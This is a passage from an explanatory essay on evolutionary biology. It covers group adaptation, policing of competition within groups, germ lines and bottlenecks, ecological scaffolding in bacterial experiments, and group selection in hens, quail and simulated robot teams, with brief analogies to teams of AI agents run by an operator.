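How much this matters is debatable. Okasha and Paternotte point out that an individual organism may also need several simultaneous mutations to reach a better phenotype, and that Grafen's proof for individuals assumes such mutations can occur. They see no reason in principle to be stricter with groups. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2025) introduce new variants as complete groups, as if a colony had migrated from elsewhere, and suggest that this might restore the missing links. An operator introduces variation this way by launching a newly designed team of AI agents with all its roles filled.

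Okasha and Paternotte also found that the ranking of the two conditions depends on which genes "no gene is expected to change" covers. If it covers only genes that are actually present, identical groups are the better case. Suppose mixed groups of two types do better than pure groups of either, and the two pure kinds are equally successful and equally common. Even with competition fully repressed, neither type gains on the other, although the groups differ in success. This contradicts link V, which implies that selection should have something to act on here.

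If the phrase also covers any conceivable inherited difference, repression is the better case. Genetically identical members can have unequal prospects, perhaps because some receive more help, and a gene that only the favoured members carried would spread. On this reading, if one accepts Okasha and Paternotte's argument about link IV, all the links hold exactly when every member of a group has the same expected success.

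Neither reading requires the members to do anything together. Okasha and Paternotte give the example of clones of aphids that never interact. The clone with the best aphids leaves the most descendants, and the links can hold, but the group has no organization that selection could have shaped. Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit and contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. To tell the two apart, Okasha and Paternotte propose a thought experiment: make some members of each group genetically different and see whether members' genes now affect their success relative to their groupmates. If so, the members had equal success only because they were alike, not because the group suppressed competition. A hundred instances of one model working on unrelated jobs would fail this test for the same reason as the aphids.

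### Whether policing is a group adaptation

Policing is behaviour that stops members from reproducing at the expense of others in their group. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing can't be a group adaptation, even though it serves the colony so well that it looks like one. In their theory, group adaptations evolve only after selection inside the group has stopped, so policing that stops this selection must have evolved for some other reason. One such reason is kin selection. A worker can be more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so eating the other workers' eggs can serve her own inclusive fitness, whether or not it is best for the colony.

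Suppose an animal punishes cheats at some cost to itself, and its whole group benefits. Selection within the group opposes punishment, so it can spread only through selection between groups. David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober therefore call this punishment a group adaptation. *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), which they wrote together, applies the term to traits that evolved because selection between groups dominated. It compares the actual outcome with what each level of selection would produce alone. Selection between groups would lead to 100% altruists, and selection within groups would lead to none. If a population ends up close to 100%, altruism is a group adaptation. If it settles near the middle, the outcome is a compromise between the two levels.

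The philosopher Ellen Clarke found no logical error on either side of the dispute in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*. On Clarke's reading, Gardner and Grafen require that a group adaptation involve no selection within the group, while Sober and Wilson require only that selection within the group make up less than half of the total. In the groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, selection between groups was more than twice as strong as selection within them. If that balance lasted until nearly everyone cooperated, Sober and Wilson would call cooperation a group adaptation and Gardner and Grafen would not.

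Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals are adapted to maximise inclusive fitness whatever the balance between levels of selection. Even a trait that evolved entirely through selection between groups therefore counts as an individual adaptation. Sober and Wilson say this violates Williams's rule, and Clarke thinks Gardner and Grafen can avoid contradiction only by using "adaptation" in two senses. Sober and Wilson allow groups to have adaptations without being organisms, but Clarke doubts that the concept of an organism is then much use.

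Evolution may also have taken different routes in different cases. Michod (2022) describes cell policing and a separate germ line (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) as the first true group-level functions in the evolution of multicellular life, a view closer to Sober and Wilson's account. Policing could have spread because it benefited the individuals that did it or because groups with policing outcompeted others. Which explanation is right is partly a factual question, so a definition of "group adaptation" can't answer it. In an AI team the question may not arise, because an operator can impose equal rewards from outside.

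### Colonies with one queen

Gardner and Grafen's proof treats all members of a group as interchangeable, so it does not cover insect colonies in which queens reproduce and workers mostly do not. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler used the word "superorganism" for such colonies in 1911. Twyman and Gardner extended the theory to colonies with one queen and any number of completely sterile workers. Because the model assumes that only the queen reproduces, the colony's reproductive success equals hers and there is no selection within the colony.

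What remains to settle is whose genes determine the colony's phenotype. Let V_q be the variance among queens in an inherited trait, and let *r* be the relatedness between a queen and her workers. Let *e_q* and *e_w* be the effects of the queen's and the workers' versions of the trait on the colony's relative success. Twyman and Gardner's results then amount to:

expected change in the average trait = V_q × (*e_q* + *r* × *e_w*)

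Under queen control, *e_w* is zero and all six links hold. This is close to the ordinary theory of individual adaptation, since the workers are in effect an extension of the queen's body. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic but don't consider it realistic.

Under worker control, *e_q* is zero. All six links still hold, but if the workers are unrelated to the queen, link V holds only trivially. Selection then changes nothing, however much the workers' genes help the colony, because those genes die with the workers. Any positive relatedness lets the queen pass on copies of those genes. By the formula, halving relatedness, *r*, halves the response without changing its direction. Under shared control, selection acts directly on the queen's genes but can act on the workers' contribution only through relatedness.

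Social insect colonies with permanently fixed castes have evolved only where queens mated with a single male, which makes the workers closely related. Yet in many of these species, queens later began to mate with several males, which lowers relatedness. According to the model, high relatedness is no longer necessary once the workers are sterile, so multiple mating can spread if it benefits the colony, for example by giving the queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

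The assumption of a single reproducer is strict. Twyman and Gardner note that researchers have described complete reproductive monopolies only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other social insects, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and ant colonies often have several reproducing queens. Either kind of extra reproduction brings back selection inside the colony, and all six links fail. Even sterile workers may conflict with the queen by favouring a different ratio of males to females, which the model can't capture because it leaves out the sexes. An AI model's weights resemble a queen in that running instances normally leave no copies of their own, but this changes if an operator also copies the instances' prompts or memories.

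### Looser criteria for an organism

As Clarke explains, under Wilson and Sober's 1989 definition an adapted group is a superorganism only if it has some form of policing and is functionally organized, with members coordinating for a common purpose as the organs of a body do. Clarke objects that Wilson and Sober don't say what this purpose is or why only some adapted groups acquire it.

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, propose that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have almost no conflicts. Cooperation and conflict are measured separately, so every group has a place on a chart with one axis for each. Queller later presented such a chart with four regions. Organisms have high cooperation and low conflict, societies have high levels of both, simple groups have little of either, and competitors have low cooperation and high conflict. The organism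 region includes honeybee colonies and the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of many small animals.

The non-interacting aphids pass Gardner and Grafen's test but fail this criterion, which requires cooperation as well as freedom from conflict. The criterion is more lenient than their test about how unity arises. *Beyond society* does not require physical contact between the parts, close relatedness, development from a single cell or even membership of the same species, so a team of agents that run on different models could qualify in principle.

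The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to how a group reproduces. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he rates collective reproducers on three scales: how narrow a bottleneck each new group passes through, how far reproduction is restricted to a germ line, and how well integrated the whole is. A one-cell bottleneck makes the members of a new body nearly identical, and a germ line means that a skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves no descendants in the next generation of bodies. Humans and oaks score high on all three scales, and buffalo herds score low. Groups such as the sea anemone colonies he describes in *Philosophy of Biology* fall in between. Some members of these colonies reproduce and others fight neighbouring colonies, but members interact only locally.

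Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) find these standards too restrictive and offer biofilms, communities of microbes that typically grow on surfaces, as a counterexample. Biofilms have repeatable life cycles and interact with their surroundings as units, and their cells exchange DNA, but they lack reproductive bottlenecks. The lack of bottlenecks counts less against the claim that biofilms can be organisms. According to *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality*, Godfrey-Smith separates organisms, which are physiologically integrated, from "Darwinian individuals", which are units of selection, and both come in degrees. A biofilm can therefore be fairly well integrated even if it doesn't clearly reproduce as a unit.

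### Groups that affect reproduction and groups that reproduce

In 1988, John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two ways to measure a group's success. One counts the new individuals its members produce, and the other counts the new groups it founds. The earlier examples with two groups of ten count only individuals, so we can't tell from them whether either group founded any new groups.

Wilson's caterpillars illustrate the first kind of counting. The survivors mix before they settle again, so no later group is the offspring of any particular earlier one. But in Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups, each new group has a parent group. Groups like the caterpillars' can change how common an individual trait is. For selection to act on a trait of the group itself, such as how it divides labour, new groups must resemble the groups they came from. Godfrey-Smith stresses that when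 we talk about fitness and heritability, we assume we know who is the parent of whom.

Clarke observes that neither Gardner and Grafen nor Sober and Wilson require groups to have offspring groups. In Gardner and Grafen's model, a group's success is the average number of offspring its members leave, and those offspring need not stay together. A group can therefore pass the strict test for adaptation without being a reproducer in Godfrey-Smith's sense. A team of AI agents has offspring if an operator copies it with all its roles and instructions, but not if the operator pools the agents from successful teams and draws new teams from the pool. When agents are pooled, the team only affects its members' success.

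### Conflict inside bodies

Taken literally, Gardner and Grafen's criterion would disqualify animals, because cells mutate after the one-cell stage and some of the mutants become cancers. *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) describes another source of conflict. Genes in the cell nucleus and genes outside it, such as those in mitochondria, are inherited differently, so what helps one set spread may harm the other. Queller and Strassmann's criterion allows for conflict more openly. Their follow-up, *The social organism* (2010), describes an organism as a bundle of adaptations nearly all directed to the same end, though some conflict may remain. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) likewise argues that conflict must be held in check for a new kind of individual to evolve, but remains important afterwards.

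Gardner and Grafen acknowledge that no real species is completely free of selection within groups. But they argue that the theory of individual adaptation also rests on ideal conditions, such as every gene having a fair chance of reaching the next generation, and biologists use it successfully even though some genes get more than a fair chance. They therefore accept groups in which internal selection has a negligible effect on how traits evolve, and suggest honeybee colonies as a candidate. This is reasonable, but it turns a sharp boundary into a matter of degree. Clarke points out that without an agreed meaning of "negligible", nobody can test the claim that complex design requires a group without internal conflict.

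How much competition within a group can be ignored depends on the trait. Suppose everyone cooperates in groups of ten, and 60% of the differences in success between members of the same group are removed. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a lone defector leaves 13.96 copies, compared with 14 for each member of a group without defectors, so defection can't spread. With a benefit of 1.2 and the same cost, groups of cooperators still do best, but a lone defector leaves 10.54 copies, compared with 10.2, so defection spreads. Preventing this would require removing about 98% of the differences. Treating the same group as one organism can therefore predict one trait correctly and another incorrectly.

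## What stops members from competing inside a group

Selection inside a group requires members to differ in some inherited way and to be rewarded for differing. The Price equation represents the inherited differences as V_W and the reward as *c*, and an arrangement that stops members from competing has to reduce at least one of them.

### How hard relatives compete

Making the members of a group similar helps less than one might expect. The biologist Steven Frank measured the competition that remains with a model that Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, introduced and that Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains step by step. Each individual has a competitiveness *z*, which is how hard it fights for a share of the group's resources. Individual *j* in group *i* then has this reproductive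 success:

*w_ij* = (*z_ij* / *z_i*) × (1 − *z_i*)

Here *z_i* is the group's average competitiveness. The first factor is the individual's share of the resources, relative to an equal share. The second is the group's output, which falls as competition rises. For example, animals that race one another for grass overgraze the pasture.

Suppose everyone has the same *z* and one individual raises its own by a small amount δ. Its groupmates tend to have the same trait, so the group's average rises by *r*δ. Frank counts an individual as a member of its own group, so *r* here is the same quantity as *F* and cannot be lower than 1/*N* in a group of *N*. The individual's share grows by the fraction (1 − *r*)δ / *z*, while the group's output shrinks by the fraction *r*δ / (1 − *z*). Competitiveness stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

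*z* = 1 − *r*

The group's output is then 1 − *z*, which equals *r*. A group with a relatedness of 0.9 still loses a tenth of its output to competition. A large family of full siblings, with *r* at about 0.5, loses half, and ten unrelated individuals lose nine-tenths. The loss disappears only when *r* is 1, because an individual that competes harder then has groupmates that all do the same, so it gains no advantage over them.

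### Starting from a single member

The simplest way to bring *r* to 1 is to start each group from one member. Every member is then a copy of the founder, so V_W is zero and all the variance lies between groups. Two unrelated founders would reduce *r* to one-half.

Copying errors make some copies differ from the rest, but a bottleneck separates the variants into different groups at the next founding. Suppose a tenth of a group's members have become defectors, and the group starts ten new groups from one random member each. On average, nine of the new groups will contain only cooperators and one will contain only defectors. The variance within the old group, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, is now entirely between the new groups. The defectors did better than the cooperators in the old group, but now they have no cooperators to exploit. If each new group had started from ten random members instead, nine-tenths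 of the variance would have stayed within groups, and most defectors would still have had cooperators to exploit.

Defectors have time to spread between one founding and the next. A group that grows from one member to *N* makes *N* − 1 copies. If a fraction *u* of those copies introduce a new defecting variant, the group acquires about *u* × *N* such variants on average. With a thousand members and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is 0.1, so roughly one group in ten acquires a defector while it grows. With a million members and the same error rate, each group acquires about a hundred. Most arise late, because half of all copies are made in the last doubling, and a late variant makes up only a tiny part of the group.

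Whether defectors stay rare depends on how long the group lasts. Suppose one member in a thousand is a defector when the group reaches full size. Members then keep replacing one another, and in each round a defector leaves 10% more copies than a cooperator. Defectors still make up less than 1% of the group after 20 rounds, but about 10% after 50 rounds and 93% after 100. A group that founds its successors after 20 rounds will therefore start very few of them from defectors, while one that takes 100 rounds will start most of them from defectors.

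A bottleneck, in which each group grows from a single founder, works best for groups that are small, short-lived or very accurately copied. It also needs selection between groups, because a group founded by a defector persists unless it is outcompeted by other groups. And it can't preserve a group that needs two unrelated kinds of member, since one founder can belong to only one kind.

### Setting the germ line apart

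Animals with billions of cells and long lives can't rely on the bottleneck alone. Many also set aside a germ line to produce eggs and sperm. The body's other cells then leave no descendants in the next body, however fast they multiply. Those cells go on mutating, so a germ line does not lower V_W among them.

The split between the germ line and the rest of the body has to come early to be effective. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reviews an idea that the biologist Leo Buss proposed in 1987. Before the split, genetically different lines of cells can compete to get into the germ line, and a successful line can spread even if it makes the body somewhat less successful. After the split, a line of cells can do better only if the whole body does better. An early split also means that later copying errors in the rest of the body cannot be inherited.

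A germ line doesn't stop cancer cells from spreading inside the body, and if they damage the body before it reproduces, they also reduce the germ cells' chances of producing offspring. But it does prevent improvements in cheating from accumulating from one body to the next, so each new cancer has to start again from healthy cells.

A few cancers have escaped even this limit. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves, in which tumour cells pass directly from one animal to another and so persist without entering the germ line. These tumours have outlived the animals they came from by many generations, and they mutate and evolve as separate populations. The paper also points out that a line of cheating cells can become the group's means of reproduction rather than a parasite, as happened in the bacterial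 experiments described below.

### Fair shares and policing

A group that benefits from differences among its members needs another way to prevent competition. The earliest cells, for instance, probably contained different kinds of self-copying molecules, so neither a common founder nor close relatedness can fully explain why these molecules worked together. One alternative is to keep the differences but stop them from giving any member an advantage over the others.

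The clearest example is meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, and each egg or sperm gets one from each pair. Normally, both chromosomes in a pair have an equal chance of being passed on. They may differ, so V_W is not zero, but the difference doesn't affect which one is passed on. A gene can then spread only by helping the whole body leave more offspring.

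Some chromosomes get more than their fair share, which biologists call meiotic drive. Harmful genes often spread along with a driving chromosome, because its advantage partly shields them from selection. Frank's 2003 review explains why selection therefore favors other genes that suppress the drive. A gene that blocks the drive is less likely to end up in offspring that carry the harmful genes. Egbert Leigh, who first explained fair meiosis this way, compared the genome to a parliament that prevents a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest.

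Policing can achieve the same result among whole individuals, but someone has to pay for it. To find out when it evolves, Frank added a second trait, *a*, for how much an individual invests in stopping competition:

*w_ij* = [*a_i* − *c_p* *a_ij* + (1 − *a_i*) *z_ij* / *z_i*] × [1 − (1 − *a_i*) *z_i*]

The group's average investment in policing, *a_i*, is the fraction of resources that members share equally. They compete for the rest as before. A member loses *c_p* for each unit it invests in policing, and competition reduces the group's output only when it escapes policing.

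Suppose nobody polices and one individual starts to invest a small amount *a*. It loses the fraction *c_p* *a* of its own success. Its group's average investment rises by *ra*, which prevents that fraction of the damage and raises the group's output by the fraction *raz* / (1 − *z*). Policing therefore spreads when

*c_p* < *rz* / (1 − *z*)

Without policing, competitiveness settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, so the condition for policing to spread becomes *c_p* < 1 − *r*. This means that policing spreads if it uses up a smaller fraction of output than competition destroys. Once it starts to spread, selection in this model pushes it towards full policing, where everyone's success is 1 − *c_p*. The table shows the outcome when *c_p* is 0.2.

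| *r* | Output without policing | Does policing spread? | Average success in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | No | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10% | Yes | 80% |

Groups of near-strangers can thus end up almost as productive as groups of close relatives, and policing evolves most easily in them. Both results seem to contradict what the theory says about relatedness. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, resolved this by following the genes for competition and policing through families of full and half siblings. When policing lowers the fitness of those who do it, selection within each family works against it, as it does against costly punishment, so policing can spread only through selection between families. At any fixed level of competition, higher relatedness makes selection between families stronger, as *rz* / (1 − *z*) also implies.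 But lower relatedness leads to fiercer competition, so policing can prevent a larger loss of productivity.

Brandvain and Wade also doubt that real populations reach Frank's end point. In their model, members that police can coexist indefinitely with siblings that don't, and further progress depends on mutations in the two traits arising in the right order. The number of generations needed is about the square of one over the mutation rate, or ten billion at one mutation per 100,000 copies.

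Frank made an even more important assumption, that policing recovers everything that competition would have destroyed. When *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (2010) relaxed this assumption, full policing no longer evolved. The same study also found that policing does worse in large groups and where relatives compete with one another, and that it persists more easily than it gets started.

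Policing can also make members more competitive while it suppresses the effects. In the original model, competing carries no direct penalty for the competitor, so as policing approaches its maximum, individuals become more competitive to win the few resources left unpoliced. With *r* at 0.1 and *c_p* at 0.2, competitiveness rises from 0.9 to about 11. If policing then lapsed and left a tenth of the resources open to competition, the group's output would fall to zero. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If competing does carry a direct penalty, competitiveness declines once policing is strong, so a lapse is less dangerous.

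Some members may do far more policing than others. In one of Frank's examples, half of each group has 7.5% more resources than average and the other half has 7.5% less. The half with more resources does all the policing, yet every member has the same reproductive success.

Honeybees show that policing can also evolve without making the group more productive. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the effective number of males the queen mated with. This is 3/4 with one mate, 1/2 with two and 0.3 with ten. Workers should therefore eat one another's eggs when the queen has mated with more than two males, as honeybee queens do. The evidence in Frank's 2003 review fits this prediction. Workers sometimes produce many of the males in species whose queens mate once, but rarely do in species whose queens mate with several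 males. Such policing moves reproduction from workers to the queen. It could lead workers to put more effort into the colony, but as of 2003 nobody had shown that it does.

### How groups can reproduce before they have evolved to

Policing can evolve in groups that never produce new groups. How groups came to reproduce is harder to explain. The usual explanation is natural selection, because reproduction is a complex trait. But selection can shape a trait of whole groups only if groups already reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that this explanation therefore makes group reproduction the cause of its own evolution.

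Rainey's proposed solution is ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups reproduce before they have evolved any ability to do so themselves. In a pond where bacteria can reach oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface, a single cell might settle on each reed and grow into a mat. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. The mat that cell came from has then, in effect, had an offspring that resembles it. Mats that last longer will leave more offspring, even if their cells grow more slowly.

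*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes an ecological scaffold as a set of separate patches with limited resources and little movement between them. A patch can be a host animal. *Individuality Through Ecology* explains a model in which cells grow on such patches, die when the food runs out and occasionally disperse to empty patches. The number of cells that disperse depends on how many are alive when dispersal happens. If dispersal comes late, a patch of fast-growing cells may already have starved, so slower-growing cells can colonize more patches even though faster-growing cells outcompete them within a patch.

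Rainey reports an experiment that used a plastic plate as the scaffold. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 of its wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together looked yellow. The two kinds were otherwise genetically identical, but the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose the 30 wells closest to an equal mix and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into new wells. In a control, they chose the 30 wells at random. After 35 rounds, every control well was green, while the selected wells were still yellow.

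Selection between wells had overcome a constant disadvantage within them, even though the wells varied little. Sampling 100 cells from an even mix changes the share of green cells by only about 5 percentage points either way. A single-cell bottleneck would have ruined the experiment, since each new well would have been all red or all green. But the researchers did all the selecting and copying, and neither kind of cell had yet evolved a way to keep the mix even.

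### Bacteria that evolved a life cycle

In longer experiments, bacteria did evolve part of the machinery that limits competition inside a group. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium whose floating mats defectors eventually sink. Defectors are inevitable in this system, where cells can divide every hour but mats reproduced only every nine days. The researchers made the defectors the germ line, the cells that start new mats, instead of trying to stop them.

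Each line of mats started from a single type of mat-forming cell in a glass vial. It had six days to form a mat that held together and produced some defectors. The researchers moved only the defectors to a fresh vial, where the defectors had three days to produce mat-forming cells again by mutation. One colony of the most common mat-forming type then started the next generation. A line died out if it failed at any step.

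The researchers first followed 120 lines, and all of them died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced defectors in time. They then divided 120 new lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a randomly chosen survivor from the same population, as on the reeds. Each population had about five such replacements per generation. After ten generations, every population still had living lines.

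The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did when each competed against the same reference strain, although their mats contained fewer cells. They had become faster and more reliable at producing the type of cell needed for the next stage. The most successful line had acquired a genetic switch. A mutation had damaged a DNA repair gene, which made the cells prone to errors when copying repeated DNA letters. A gene that controls the mat's glue contained a run of seven identical letters, so these errors could add a letter, which turned the glue gene off, or remove it again, which turned the gene back on. When researchers restored the repair gene, the line became much worse at completing the cycle.

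In a parallel treatment, a bottleneck and selection between groups were not enough to produce a new way of reproducing. The treatment had the same bottleneck and the same replacement of failed lines, but the researchers discarded the defectors and started every stage from mat-forming cells. These lines improved, but so did their individual cells, which was enough to explain the lines' success, much as a team of fast agents does well because each agent is fast. Defectors took longer to appear than in the ancestors, which hints that suppression had begun to evolve. The tendency to produce defectors therefore rose only where lines needed defectors to reproduce.

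Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the success of the lines had become "decoupled" from the success of their cells. Several of them later rejected that interpretation. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue that the experiment measured the success of lines over a whole life cycle but that of cells over only part of one. Because a line consists of its cells, the two must increase at the same rate over the same long period, once the mix of group sizes is stable. This correction removes the idea that reproductive success moves from cells to groups, but the evidence for the switch doesn't depend on the comparison. Bourrat and colleagues recommend looking instead for changes in traits, especially changes that free cells from an old trade-off, as a sign that a new kind of individual is evolving.

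A later three-year experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025), produced a more elaborate switch. It used four populations of eight lines, and each line had to alternate between mat-forming cells and defectors. One population died out at the 48th change. Two evolved high mutation rates throughout their DNA, about 300 times the original rate. The fourth went through 80 changes and more than 500 mutations, many of them dead ends. Eventually one line duplicated a seven-letter sequence in a gene that controls the glue. Further copies raised the mutation rate at that spot further, to about 10,000 times the starting rate. As lines with this switch spread, the share of lines that died at each change fell from 26% to 10%.

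Being able to change type later gives a cell no immediate benefit. The ability spread because lines without it kept dying and lines with it replaced them. Barnett and colleagues found that all four populations would have died out early if surviving lines had not been able to replace failed ones.

These results only partly answer the puzzle. They show that selection can start to build a group's own means of reproduction once something else makes the group reproduce. They can't show how often suitable surroundings occur in nature, and the researchers never removed the scaffold. *Scaffolding individuality* distinguishes groups that evolve like individuals because of their surroundings from full individuals, which also need an internal mechanism such as policing. The mats had an internal switch but still depended on someone to move them from vial to vial.

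*Design for an Individual* also objects that if members can change how groups form, they may evolve to undermine the scaffold, for example by scattering when they should stay together. It argues instead for explanations in which members evolve traits that change the structure of their groups, such as the number of founders. In models, selection sometimes favours structural changes that increase cooperation, without help from the surroundings.

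Even an intact scaffold can lose its effect when groups do well. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) took the best line from the 2014 experiment and ran it for ten more generations, with and without its switch, in standard vials and in vials twice as wide, with 48 lines in each of the four treatments. Wide vials were much harder at first. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in them, compared with 3 of 96 in standard vials. Lines without the switch barely survived in wide vials, and did so because a mutation in a different repair gene gave a single line a new way of switching, and its descendants replaced all the others.

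The lines that had the switch and stayed in standard vials had the easiest task, and few of them died. Yet their mats became less durable, and their performance declined after the third generation. Doulcier and colleagues think this was probably because so few lines died that better lines had little chance to replace worse ones, while selection among the cells inside each line continued as before.

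## Experiments that selected whole groups of hens and simulated robots

In the bacterial experiments, a surviving line replaced any line that failed. Animal breeders and programmers have more control over selection because they can score every group, choose which ones reproduce, and decide whether members of a group compete with one another to become parents. A developer who runs many teams of AI agents and copies the best ones has much the same control.

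### Hens bred by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers often trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage, but trimming can cause lasting pain. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began testing whether breeding could solve the problem instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he filled each cage with hens that had the same father. He then bred from or rejected each family as a whole, depending on how long its hens survived and how many eggs they laid.

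| Selected line, yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old rate of 0.52 eggs a day, a hen that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for 90 of the 146 extra eggs. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising by about 4% per generation.

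For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line with about as many breeding birds, but housed those hens alone, where no other hen could peck them. Their mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1%, so the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. This doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages, which Craig and Muir (1996) tested in a companion paper. They compared the selected line after seven generations with unselected hens and a commercial strain. All the hens had intact beaks, and each stock was kept in both single cages and cages of twelve. The selected hens had better plumage and less cannibalism than the other two stocks.

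### Why breeding from the best layers can backfire

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a flock also tend to be the most aggressive, and they do well partly at the expense of the hens around them. When breeders try to get more eggs by breeding from the hens that lay the most, the daughters share cages with other aggressive hens.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that survival got worse when Muir's group selected individual hens from the same original stock. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports a similar result in a commercial strain. Over more than 20 years of selection, egg production rose, but deaths from pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks increased about tenfold.

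Muir and colleagues bred quail for their weight at 43 days to measure how much the make-up of a cage matters. Each cage held 16 birds that shared a fixed daily ration. One line lived in cages of half-siblings, and the other in cages where no two birds had the same father. In both lines, the researchers selected individual birds using a score that combined each bird's own weight with its relatives' weights. When relatives shared a cage, this score also reflected how well the cage had done. Birds that died young, usually because of fighting or pecking, counted as weighing nothing. Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

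The theory behind the experiment explains most of this difference. Each bird's genes affect its own weight and also the weight of every cage-mate. Let V_D be the variance of the first effect, V_S the variance of the second, and *C* the covariance between them. In the simplest version of the theory, choosing the heaviest birds changes the average weight in proportion to

V_D + (*n* − 1)*C* + *r*(*n* − 1)[*C* + (*n* − 1)V_S]

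where *n* is the number of birds in a cage and *r* is the relatedness between cage-mates. Muir and colleagues estimated V_D at 24.6, V_S at 1.04 and *C* at −1.2. The negative *C* means that birds with genes for fast growth tended to hold back their cage-mates. With 16 unrelated birds in a cage, the expression comes to 24.6 − 18, or 6.6, so the harm to cage-mates cancels almost three-quarters of the gain. Half-siblings have an *r* of one-quarter, which adds 54 and makes the total 60.6, about nine times as much. A quail among gentle relatives grows well and probably carries genes for gentleness itself, so choosing heavy birds now also favours gentle ones.

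In the same formula, if *C* were −2, the expression for unrelated birds would be −5.4, so breeding from the heaviest birds would make the average bird lighter.

But breeding from whole families means that fewer families supply the next generation's parents, so inbreeding increases and useful genes disappear by chance. Muir and colleagues therefore recommend keeping relatives together but choosing individual birds, with some weight on how the whole cage did. They calculate that a 20% weight would be enough for a nearly optimal response to selection.

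### Robots in identical and mixed teams

Muir's hens were related and he selected them by group, so his experiment can't show how much each factor contributed. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied the two separately. They simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that had three minutes to push tokens to a white wall. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the strengths of its connections served as the robot's genes.

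A single robot could push a small token, and only the robot that delivered it earned a point. At least two robots were needed to push a large token, but delivering it earned a point for every member of the team, including those that hadn't helped. The first task had six small tokens, the second had four large ones, and the third had all ten. In the third task, a robot that ignored the large tokens always scored more than teammates that pushed them, even though a large token was worth ten times as much to the team as a small one.

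Some teams consisted of ten clones, and others of ten robots no more alike than any two picked at random from the population. The algorithm gave more offspring either to robots with high individual scores or to teams with high total scores. Waibel and colleagues ran each combination of team type and selection method 20 times on each task, with 100 teams and 300 generations per run.

| Team members and unit of selection | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
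|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, individual | Middle | Best | Best; mostly large tokens |
| Identical, team | Middle | Best | Best; mostly large tokens |
| Mixed, individual | Best | Worse | Worse; mostly small tokens |
| Mixed, team | Worst | Worse | Worse; mostly large tokens |

When all ten robots in a team had the same genes, it made no difference whether the algorithm selected individual robots or whole teams, because favouring one member had the same effect as favouring all of them.

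Mixed teams did better than teams of clones only in the first task, and only when the algorithm selected individuals. They did better because the algorithm could try more sets of genes, not because they divided up the work. A hundred mixed teams contain a thousand different sets of genes, while a hundred teams of clones contain only a hundred. When the researchers gave both kinds of team the same number of gene sets and tested each set the same number of times, the advantage disappeared.

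Under individual selection in mixed teams, robots defected in the third task, collecting most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Team selection removed the gain from outscoring teammates and turned the robots towards the large tokens, but their total score was no better. When teams of ten are formed at random, only a tenth of the variance is between teams. Good robots often end up in bad teams, and bad robots in good ones, so team selection improves their skills very slowly. Muir caged half-sister hens in groups of nine, and about a third of the variance was between cages.

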